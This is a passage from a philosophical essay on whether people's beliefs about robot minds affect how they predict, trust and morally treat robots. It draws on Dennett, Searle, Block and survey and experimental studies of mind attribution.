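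At the end, the researchers would ask participants whether the robot has thoughts, with "don't know" as a possible answer, and ask again what it can detect. The first question is needed because, if the predictions didn't differ, the reason might be that the story convinced nobody. The second would show whether the story had also changed people's view of the robot's senses. Some participants should answer both questions on another day, in case making the predictions affects their answers.

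The researchers should control only what participants are shown about the robot's abilities, and let them draw their own conclusions from the story, including any about boredom.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that, after seeing the robot fail to detect hidden objects, 80% of people predict the left-hand cupboard, whichever story they hear. To have a good chance of ruling out a difference of ten percentage points between the stories, by the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 275 people for each story, or 550 in total. They would need roughly another 550 who had seen the robot succeed.

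## What the belief does seem to affect

Suppose the kitchen robot is old and its owner is thinking of scrapping it. Someone who believes the robot can suffer has a reason to hesitate, because scrapping it might be cruel. Someone who doesn't believe this lacks that reason, even if they have always agreed with the believer about where the robot would look for the cup. So believing that robots have minds could greatly affect how people treat them without affecting how people predict their behaviour.

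### Predicting and caring

In *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, published in Scientific American, the philosopher Joshua Knobe describes a study he published with fellow philosopher Jesse Prinz in 2008. People accepted sentences saying that Acme Corporation believes, intends or wants something, but were reluctant to say that it was getting depressed or experiencing great joy. According to Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, Knobe and Prinz suggested that people ascribe beliefs and goals widely because this helps them predict behaviour, but ascribe feelings in connection with moral concern. People might then be more selective about ascribing feelings, and require a body, for example.

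If this is right, people can predict a robot's behaviour from its beliefs and goals without judging whether it can feel, and need to decide that only when choosing how to treat it.

In experiments published in 2010, Bryce Huebner asked people about a robot that behaves exactly like a human. They readily agreed that it had beliefs, such as that triangles have three sides, but were divided about whether it had feelings. Knobe overstates this result in writing that they were not willing to say it feels happy when it gets what it wants. Huebner's statistics imply that at most 11 of the 28 people who judged the version with a computer for a brain disagreed that it feels happy. In a similar experiment, nine of 23 people agreed that a robot with a human brain felt pain, seven disagreed and seven did neither.

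Sytsma and Machery objected that Knobe and Prinz had compared companies with individuals, which differ in how they are organised and what they can do. Theriault and Young note that a company cannot cry or lose sleep. If that is why people won't call Acme depressed, they are treating depression as a state that shows up in behaviour, which makes it useful for prediction. Fear is a clearer case, since anyone who says a dog is afraid of fireworks expects it to hide when they start. The contrast may also depend on culture. Students in Hong Kong drew it too, but less sharply than American students, and later studies with stricter designs did not reproduce it.

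Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack had already described the moral side of this contrast in 2006, when they proposed that people take a "phenomenal stance" as well as the intentional stance. To take the phenomenal stance is to ascribe emotional experience to something. They held that other creatures' suffering is "primitively morally compelling", so that anyone who recognises it feels concern without needing a further argument.

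Part of their evidence comes from psychopathy. Psychopaths do well on tests of working out what other people think, but are much less moved than most people by others' distress. Robbins and Jack argued that autism shows the reverse pattern. Theriault and Young call this claim controversial, because autistic people vary so much and some find it hard to recognise even basic emotions.

The evidence about psychopaths is also a problem for the theory. Psychopaths can read emotions from photographs of eyes, so they seem able to ascribe a feeling without caring about it. Robbins and Jack could answer that a psychopath works out what the other person feels but does not share the feeling. But that would mean concern comes from sharing a feeling, so someone could sincerely believe that a robot suffers and remain unmoved.

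Huebner and Michał Wyrwa raise a different objection, about which mental states matter. Huebner argues that the philosophers' notion of phenomenal consciousness (what it is like to have an experience) misses what pain and emotion have in common in ordinary thinking. He still holds that people separate mere things from subjects of moral concern largely by the mental states they ascribe to them. Wyrwa (2025), in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, argues that ordinary people have no concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that their concern for a being depends on the emotions and moods they ascribe to it. He also reports that ascribing some conscious states to a being lowers people's concern for it. Many people said that the robot Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain. A person could believe that Jimmy really sees red and still find nothing wrong with scrapping it.

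### How wrong it is to harm a robot

When Gray, Gray and Wegner had people compare 13 characters, they also asked which one it would be more painful to harm. The answers correlated strongly with the characters' ratings for experience (0.85) and weakly with those for agency (0.26). But Kismet was the only robot among the 13, so the result provides little evidence about differences between machines.

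In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States to each rate 13 of 26 things on scales from 0 to 100. Fourteen were AI systems, some with bodies and some without, and the rest ranged from a rock to an adult human. Besides agency and experience, people rated moral agency (how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how much blame it would deserve) and moral patiency (how wrong it would be to harm the thing, and how much moral concern it deserves).

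| Rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (22) | Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy (39) | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner (5) | Jennie (17) | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23) | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car (55) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba (18) | Jennie (36) | 95 |

Among the AI systems, a ten-point increase in the experience rating was associated with a 4.3-point increase in moral patiency, compared with 2.0 points for the same increase in agency. This fits the idea that people protect what they think can feel, but the pattern is modest, as the two ratings together accounted for 18% of the variation in moral patiency.

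Perceived experience and agency also leave most of the gap in moral patiency between Jennie and Roomba unexplained. Jennie scored 12 points higher than Roomba for experience, which would predict a gap of about five points in moral patiency. The actual gap was 17.5 points. Agency can't account for the rest, because Jennie had the lowest agency score of all. Ladak and colleagues suggest that having a body may matter, since the four AI systems with the highest moral patiency all have one, but Roomba also has a body and had the lowest moral patiency.

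People can also care about things they think have no mind. The participants gave a river almost no agency or experience, yet rated it above every AI system for moral patiency. Some owners might likewise object to smashing a robot because it is useful, beautiful or expensive.

These results are only correlations. People rated a robot's mind and its moral standing on the same page, so someone charmed by a picture of a robot puppy may have rated it higher on both. Moral concern could even lead people to believe that a robot has a mind. Theriault and Young describe a theory that people who see a wrongdoer tend to infer a suffering victim. If that applies to machines, watching somebody kick a robot dog could make people more inclined to think it feels pain.

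Experiments can test which way the influence runs, at least for imaginary machines. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 1,163 people judged how wrong it would be to harm various artificial beings. The researchers randomly varied 11 features of the descriptions, and the capacity to express emotion was among the most influential. Describing a machine as able to express emotion therefore makes people judge harming it to be more wrong. But the descriptions varied what the machine could do, and readers may have responded to that without concluding that it felt anything.

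Huebner and Prinz came closer to varying the belief itself. They told 89 people about an android that looked and behaved like an ordinary human, and about a scientist who switched it off and erased its program without asking. Some read that the android could feel pain, and others that it had hopes, fears and other emotions. The two groups rated the scientist's action 3.10 and 3.21 on average, on a scale from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (forbidden), so both leaned slightly towards permitting it. Nobody read about an android that felt nothing, so the results don't show how much difference the feelings made.

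Feelings may not be the only mental states that affect whether people think something deserves moral consideration. In a 2012 study that Theriault and Young describe, Sytsma and Machery asked people whether lethal experiments would be acceptable. The answers depended on capacity for experience when the subjects were monkeys, but on agency, not experience, when they were a newly discovered alien race. People may think about robots a little more as they think about aliens, since Ladak and colleagues found that agency counted for nearly twice as much towards the moral patiency of AI systems as towards that of other things. Someone who thinks a robot can plan but not feel could therefore still think it deserves some moral consideration.

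Surveys on legal protection show what people think sentient machines would deserve. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023, when only about a fifth believed that any AI was sentient. Even if everyone in that fifth supported rights, nearly half of the supporters did not hold that belief. One can consistently think that a sentient robot would deserve rights and that none exists. But the figure does not show that people who believe in machine sentience are readier than others to protect the robots they know. The belief could also lead people to oppose building such machines, and 69% supported banning sentient AI.

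Anthis and colleagues also cite a study by Lima and others that asked people about 11 possible rights for AI. People tended to reject all of them except protection from cruel treatment. That suggests they were thinking about whether AI can suffer, although some may think that cruelty to machines is bad for the people who practise it.

Blame follows a different pattern. In the study by Ladak and colleagues, participants rated the Tesla's moral agency about as high as a chimpanzee's. Ratings of agency and experience predicted moral agency about equally well, but together they explained only 11% of the variation. Cicero ranked first for agency but near the bottom for moral agency. The researchers suggest that participants were thinking of the damage each system could do, and worry that blame may shift from a car's makers to the car. Their measure cannot quite show such a shift, because one of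 its two questions asked how wrong it would be for the car to harm a person. Someone might rate this as very wrong because being run over is terrible, and still blame only Tesla.

### Trust

Trusting a robot can mean expecting it to do a job well or believing that it has good intentions. A patient may trust a hospital robot to bring the right tablets without supposing that it cares about her. She has a reason to rely on it if she thinks it is competent, but believing that it has feelings doesn't obviously give her another, since many creatures with feelings couldn't do the job.

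The clearest evidence concerns chatbots, and it fits this distinction. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), participants rated a language model's mental states and did a task in which they could revise their answers after seeing its advice. Participants who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more, but those who credited it with more capacity for experience did not, and if anything followed it less. These findings are also correlations. General enthusiasm for AI might explain why some people both rated the model as intelligent and took its advice, but it would not explain the different result for experience.

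In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn let everyone talk to the same system, but told some participants that it had caring motives, some that it had manipulative motives and some that it had no motives. People who thought it cared found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. But as in the experiments with game partners and gazes, the instructions changed what people could expect the system to do as well as what they believed about its motives.

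Companies that sell robots often give their customers such hints. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 470 people to see language models presented as machines, tools or companions. People shown the companion version attributed more mental capacities to the models. If people respond to robots in the same way, an advertisement that calls a robot a friend could change what buyers believe about its mind before they see it do anything. Judging by the results of Colombatto and colleagues, whether buyers then rely on the robot more should depend on which mental capacities the advertisement implies.

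### A mind like ours

Datteri connects belief with interaction by a longer route. He imagines that John believes other people have mental states and that robots have none. John's idea of the robot's mind then differs from his idea of a human mind in a basic respect, so he will not see the robot as psychologically human-like. Since how human-like a robot seems can affect how people deal with it, John's belief may change how he deals with the robot. The steps have very different support:

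| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Whether a person thinks a mind is real is part of how they picture it | Follows from Datteri's definitions |
| A realist about humans who is a denier about robots will see the robot's mind as less human-like | Conjecture |
| How human-like a robot seems affects how people interact with it | Experiments, mostly comparing robots that look, sound or move differently |
| So beliefs about robot minds affect interaction | Conjecture, which needs both of the previous steps |

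Datteri cites studies in which more human-like robots raised people's expectations of what the robots could think and feel, made conversations more pleasant and affected how well people worked with them. But a robot's face or voice may also affect people in ways that don't depend on what they believe about its mind.

The conjecture about John also depends on what "human-like" means. A pilot knows that a good flight simulator never leaves the ground, but may say that using it is very like flying because it responds to the controls as an aircraft does. Similarly, John might deny that the robot has a mind but still call its mind human-like, in the sense that the robot remembers, plans and makes mistakes much as people do. Datteri treats likeness as all or nothing, and admits that this is an oversimplification. On his account, John would also find a robot human-like if he believed that neither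 robots nor people have minds, which sounds odd unless likeness means only that John gives the same answer about both.

Even if John believes that both people and robots really have mental states, he may not see the robot as human-like, because he may think it wants to recharge its battery, which is not something people want. He might also use mental states to predict the robot's behaviour without believing it has them. Datteri holds that this need not make the robot seem any more human-like to John, since likeness in Datteri's sense depends on what John believes, not on what he assumes in order to make predictions.

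### Back to prediction

Moral concern might also change predictions. Someone who thinks a robot feels pain may expect it to dodge a second blow or resist repair. As with boredom, the belief would affect the prediction by adding to the states the person ascribes to the robot.

That is a conjecture. It would take an experiment to find out whether people who think a robot can feel also expect it to flinch.

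Concern for the robot could also stop people from correcting mistaken predictions. The believer who expected the kitchen robot to be fed up by the twentieth request may think it unkind to ask more than five times. The denier keeps asking and learns that the robot never slows down. The two could go on making different predictions, even though both would change their minds if they saw the same behaviour.

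In an anecdote about the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which Theriault and Young take from a book by Nate Silver, prediction influences belief. Kasparov had beaten IBM's computer Deep Blue in an earlier match partly by taking the design stance. He knew that it relied on records of past games in the opening, so he played openings that masters rarely used. In the first game of their 1997 match, Deep Blue made a rook move that he couldn't explain from what he knew about its design. One possibility was that it saw much further ahead than anyone had thought. During the next game, he accused IBM of letting a human grandmaster choose some of its moves. In fact, a bug had caused the computer to choose the rook move at random. Kasparov may never have believed that the computer itself had a mind, but a failed prediction led him to suspect that a human mind was choosing some of its moves.

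There is also experimental evidence that trying to predict what robots will do makes people more likely to see minds in them. Theriault and Young describe a 2010 study by Waytz and colleagues in which people watched videos of robots that did not look human. Each video stopped partway through an action, for example when a robot had cleared the dishes from a table, and viewers read two options for what it might do next, such as putting them in a drawer or on the counter. Some viewers earned a bonus for predicting correctly, while the others only read the options and watched. Afterwards, those paid to predict gave the robots higher ratings for having intentions, emotions, consciousness and a mind of their own. So if a survey found that the people who predict robots most often are also the most likely to see minds in them, the predicting might have produced the belief.

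## What follows for whether machines have minds

Kasparov suspected that there was a mind behind Deep Blue's rook move because he had failed to predict it, and he was wrong. People can also argue from successful predictions, from majority opinion or from their own impressions to a conclusion about whether robots have minds. Four such inferences are tempting, and each needs a premise that is easy to leave unstated:

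| Starting point | Premise needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The intentional stance predicts this robot well | Anything the stance predicts well has beliefs | It has beliefs |
| Most people deny that robots have minds | Most people are right about this | Robots have none |
| People cannot help seeing a mind in this robot | People get this impression only where there is a mind | There is one |
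| Believing in a robot's mind makes no difference to predicting it | If believing an answer makes no difference to prediction, the question is empty | The reality question is empty |

### From good predictions to beliefs

An owner who predicts her robot mower's path by what it "wants" and "thinks" may begin to wonder whether it really wants and thinks. Dennett set that question aside in 1971 but answered it in *True Believers* (1981). On this view, having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great quantity. The kitchen robot believes that the cup is on the left if the most predictive interpretation of the robot includes that belief.

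This standard looks too easy to meet. A lecturer could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because the lecturer already knew it would not move, and chose the belief and desire to fit that knowledge.

The standard also seems to make belief depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a robot completely may not need the stance, and it would be odd if the robot had beliefs for its owner but not for the engineer. Dennett discusses a case, suggested by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone. They foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares. But countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians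 who don't notice this have missed something real. People can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

### Why a pattern is not a fiction

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls his own view of beliefs a mild realism, though readers often take him to mean that beliefs are useful fictions. His earlier writing gives some support to that reading. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which he sketches an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, only an indispensable way of talking.

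The main example in Dennett's "Real Patterns" is a picture made of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety, that looks like five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, so if ten dots don't fit, the list takes about 100 bits and the whole message is far shorter than 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

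Similarly, a complete record of the kitchen robot's motor commands over a year would be enormous, but the rule "It looks for each thing where it last saw it", plus a list of exceptions, might cover most of what it did in a few pages. Someone who treats the robot's belief as a useful fiction thinks the statement "the robot believes the cup is on the left" is convenient but false. Dennett would think it true, provided the robot's behaviour really has the pattern. Astrologers find patterns too, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling these patterns to others, never by betting on them.

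Such a pattern remains even when we know exactly how the machine works. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule. A cell with two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so such an arrangement could play chess. An observer who knows the rule could predict every cell with certainty, but would have to calculate the states of trillions of them. Recognising that the cells are playing chess would let the observer predict the next move in moments, with some risk of error.

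Philosophers still disagree about how realist this view is. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how committed *Real Patterns* is to realism and proposes a stricter test, under which a system truly has the pattern only if a short program can compute the system's interpretation. An interpretation of a robot that needed a new ad hoc explanation for every move would presumably fail this test.

### Searle's thirsty lawn

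Searle thinks that describing a thing as having a mental state can be useful for predicting its behaviour without being literally true, however well the predictions succeed. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares three remarks about thirst. A person who says "I am thirsty" reports a real mental state, which has what he calls intrinsic intentionality. A person who says that the lawn is thirsty describes it only as if it had such a state. A French sentence about being thirsty has a real meaning, but that meaning derives from the people who use the language.

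Searle treats talk of what thermostats perceive and carburettors know like talk of a thirsty lawn, as harmless unless someone takes it literally. He says a map of California has real but derived intentionality, so he could say that a mower's stored map is about the garden because its makers meant it to be. He argues that if there were no difference between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, everything would have a mind, since even a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and followed the rule *s* = ½*gt*² to get there.

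In his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), Dennett complains that he had raised and answered this argument a dozen years earlier, using the example of a lectern. His answer also applies to the stone, because anyone who can use the formula already knows where the stone will be, so ascribing a desire to it adds nothing.

In the review, Dennett also asks how anyone could apply the distinction. Suppose neuroscientists find one state in a spider's nervous system that seems to represent where the fly is, and another that seems to represent the best route to it. For Searle, these states are really about the fly only if the spider is conscious, and he admits he has no idea whether fleas or snails are conscious. Dennett is right that this makes the distinction hard to apply, but the distinction can still be real even if people often can't tell which side of it something falls on.

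Dennett's more constructive reply starts with a simple thermostat and improves it. The thermostat's states could just as well be about the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. By then it would be suited to hardly anything except controlling a building's heating. He thinks there is no single step at which it starts to represent the world. Searle can accept every improvement and still say the machine only behaves as if its states were about something. He then has to say what is missing, and his answer is consciousness, because he holds that a state can be about something only if its owner could, in principle, become conscious of it.

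### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block thinks that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines a machine that converses by typing. Its programmers have listed every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence from it. After the person replies, the machine repeats the search with all three sentences. It could talk sensibly about anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply.

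Block extends the idea to robots. If a robot's senses can register only a finite number of different inputs, programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for every possible sequence of them. Someone using the intentional stance would predict this robot's behaviour as well as they predict a person's. Block was arguing against a behaviourist account of intelligence, but the example raises the same problem for Dennett's account of belief.

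*True Believers* does not mention Block, but it contains material for a reply to him. Dennett observes that when designers add a few more inputs or words to a system, its complexity tends to explode, and that the brain has somehow solved this problem. Block's own rough figures show how poorly a list of conversations would handle it. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark, but if the person types 50 of the 100 sentences, the list must still contain 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

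Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This seems a fair answer to anyone who says that predictability is "all there is" to belief. A defender could add that the behaviour must not come from an impossibly long list, but that would concede Block's point that what happens inside the machine matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also disagrees with Block, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

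The dispute matters less for robots that someone could build. A robot that fetches one cup from one of two cupboards could work from a table with two rows, so we learn little about what is inside it from predicting it correctly. If it kept track of 40 objects, each in any of ten cupboards, a table with a row for every arrangement would need 10⁴⁰ rows. Anyone who saw it handle many arrangements that its makers had never tried could rule out such a table, but it might still be using 40 stored locations and a simple search. Dennett would presumably count the stored locations as modest beliefs. Block might want something richer, which he suggests could involve learning and general principles of problem-solving.

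Unless we accept Dennett's account of belief, predicting a robot's behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it doesn't prove that it has them. Such predictions may still be evidence that it does, and stronger evidence the more varied the behaviour they cover.

The independence claim doesn't depend on Dennett's account, because it is about what people predict, not what beliefs are. Searle is willing to say that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature, and he could predict the kitchen robot's next move just as Dennett would. Papagni and Koeszegi recommend the intentional stance to users of robots but reject Dennett's behaviourism, and suggest that researchers speak of "seemingly intentional behaviour" instead. One can also accept Dennett's account and reject the independence claim. By his standard, a robot has beliefs if the intentional stance would predict its behaviour well, even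 if its owner never tries the stance because she is sure the robot is a mere machine. If someone who denies that a robot has beliefs successfully predicts its behaviour for years by pretending that it does, Dennett's account implies that the beliefs she attributed to it were real.

### What a majority can show

The second inference starts from a majority of deniers, which the Swedish survey found but the US national survey did not.

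Even a large majority would be good evidence about whether robots have minds only if people judged independently and each was more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, it will be wrong just as often. Nobody knows whether people are more likely to be right or wrong about robots. Their judgements also aren't independent. Thellman and Ziemke call the idea that robots do not have minds a cultural platitude, and a thousand people who repeat a platitude provide little more evidence than one person does.

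The reasons the Swedish deniers gave for thinking that robots have no minds deserve more attention than the number of deniers. Two of those reasons were that robots are programmed and that they have no biology. Block, who does not readily credit machines with intelligence, gives grounds for doubting both. He argues that if programmers gave a machine ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a great deal to produce it. He also imagines Martians who write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. Having no biology at all is a bigger difference than this, so the example weakens the biological objection to robot minds but doesn't refute it.

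Ordinary opinion is better evidence about what words mean than about what goes on inside a particular robot, because people who answer surveys have no special knowledge of the robot's workings. If hardly anyone would call a thermostat's state a belief, even after learning all about thermostats, a theory that calls it one may be about something other than belief.

Searle wrote in 1992 that, outside philosophy, nobody has a hypothesis that other people are conscious and that chairs, computers and cars are not. He said people simply treat other people differently from these objects. This may have been true of computers then, but many people now say they are not sure whether sentient robots or AIs exist.

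### Minds that people cannot help seeing

The impression that something has a mind is evidence that it does only if people get that impression more often from things with minds than from things without them. For most of history, anything that had a face and answered questions was a person, so the impression was reliable. Designers can now build robots that have faces and answer questions. Suppose a robot would give 95% of people the impression if it had a mind and 90% if it didn't. Someone who had put the chance that it has a mind at 10%, and then got the impression, should raise that estimate to only about 10.5%.

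Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitates a psychiatrist. If someone types a sentence containing "father", it may respond with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. If it finds no keyword, it can return to an earlier remark or use a stock reply. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thinks it is silly to make whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its judges are. He adds that judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought seems mechanical.

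Drawing eyes on a robot may make people see more of a mind in it, but does not give it a mind. Even if that impression is hard to resist, it is not enough on Dennett's account, which requires that treating the robot as having beliefs and desires accurately predicts its behaviour.

### "Perceived into existence"

Some writers would say this criticism assumes the wrong view of what a mind is, or of what gives something the status of having one. Koban and Banks report that the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2011 for basing a robot's status on whether it appears to have the relevant qualities, not on whether it has them. David Gunkel describes the usual Western approach as checking for properties such as rationality, self-consciousness and the capacity to suffer. He too would rather start from how people relate to the robot. The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Kurt Gray wrote in 2016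 that minds are "perceived into existence".

Koban and Banks conclude that whether a robot counts as a being is a matter of psychological and social construction. The argument for this view is based on the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another being's inner states, and anyone who infers them from behaviour could be misled by a mere display. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a fact can be unobservable without depending on what people believe. Nobody could observe the far side of the moon until 1959, but it had craters regardless of people's opinions about it.

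Wegner and Gray's phrase is plausible if it means that people decide whether something has a mind by how it seems to them, which is roughly how Koban and Banks explain it. Taken literally, it would mean that the robot Ray had a mind for about half of the people who judged it and no mind for the rest. It would also fail to explain the perceivers' own minds, since they must already have minds to perceive one.

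The view is much stronger when it concerns social standing. Whether someone is a guest or a colleague depends largely on how other people treat them. Koban and Banks mention soldiers who gave helper robots military honours and funerals, and people can honour a machine like this whether or not it has a mind. But whether a robot is in pain is a question about the robot, and saying that people treat it as if it were in pain doesn't answer it. If a robot's pain depended on how people treated it, a community that treated a robot as scrap could not be overlooking any pain.

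### Whether the question is empty

Whether a robot has a mind could affect what it does even if people's beliefs about its mind do not affect their predictions. Similarly, a sailor who reads the time of high water from a printed table will make the same prediction whatever he believes about the moon, but the moon still causes the tides. The fourth inference, that it is an empty question whether robots have minds, therefore fails even if the independence claim is true in all its versions.

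Dennett also thinks the question has an answer, which depends on how well the intentional stance predicts the machine's behaviour. But he thinks some narrower questions have no answer. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well overall and treat their mistakes as noise, but they may disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. If neither predicts better in the long run, Dennett holds that no deeper fact settles which of them has described her real beliefs.

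The robot vacuum cleaner could be a case like Ella's. It turned away from the kitchen either irrationally or because it believed there was a better docking station elsewhere. With a robot, an engineer can also search the memory for a record of such a station. That might settle the question for Jerry Fodor, who thought of beliefs as structures inside the believer, but not necessarily for Dennett.

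The importance of successful prediction also depends on the kind of mental state. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and goals consists in being successfully predictable by ascribing them. Someone who agrees with Block could accept such success as evidence of the right sort of processing. Successful prediction shows much less about whether a robot has conscious experience. Suppose the kitchen robot does slow down and complain after the twentieth request. Ascribing boredom to it now predicts its behaviour well, but the predictions would be just as good if the robot felt nothing.

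An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that when physicists say heat is the motion of molecules, they mean the heat in the stove, not how it feels to someone who touches it. They can leave out the feeling because they aren't trying to explain it. But an explanation of experience has to include the feeling, so an account of boredom that mentions only what bored things do is incomplete.

Searle imagines doctors gradually replacing a person's failing brain with silicon chips. He thinks it logically possible that her experience would continue unchanged, but also that it would shrink to nothing while her body behaved as before, saying that it sees a red object when she has gone blind. If the second outcome is possible, successfully predicting something's behaviour could never prove that it is conscious. Dennett replies that Searle has overlooked the possibility that a new, silicon consciousness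 has taken over the body. He adds that, in Searle's scenario, neither the doctors nor the fading patient could tell whether this had happened.

Dennett notes that Searle credits consciousness with making animals more flexible and creative. If Searle is right, flexible behaviour is some evidence of consciousness. It is weaker evidence in a robot, because engineers may have found another way to produce the flexibility, just as they built aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings.

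Searle and Dennett would both reject a sharp division between the evidence for belief and the evidence for experience. Searle holds that a robot that could never be conscious has no beliefs, however well anyone predicts its behaviour. Dennett expects analysis to show that consciousness is not irreducibly subjective, and that an outside investigator could in principle discover everything about it.

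Searle holds that behaviour helps us discover mental states only because it is connected to the causal structure of whatever produces it. This is plausible even if one rejects the rest of his view. If an engineer opened the complaining robot and found only a counter that triggers a sigh when it reaches twenty, she would have good reason to doubt that the robot had ever been bored, even if everyone who ascribed boredom to it had predicted the sigh.
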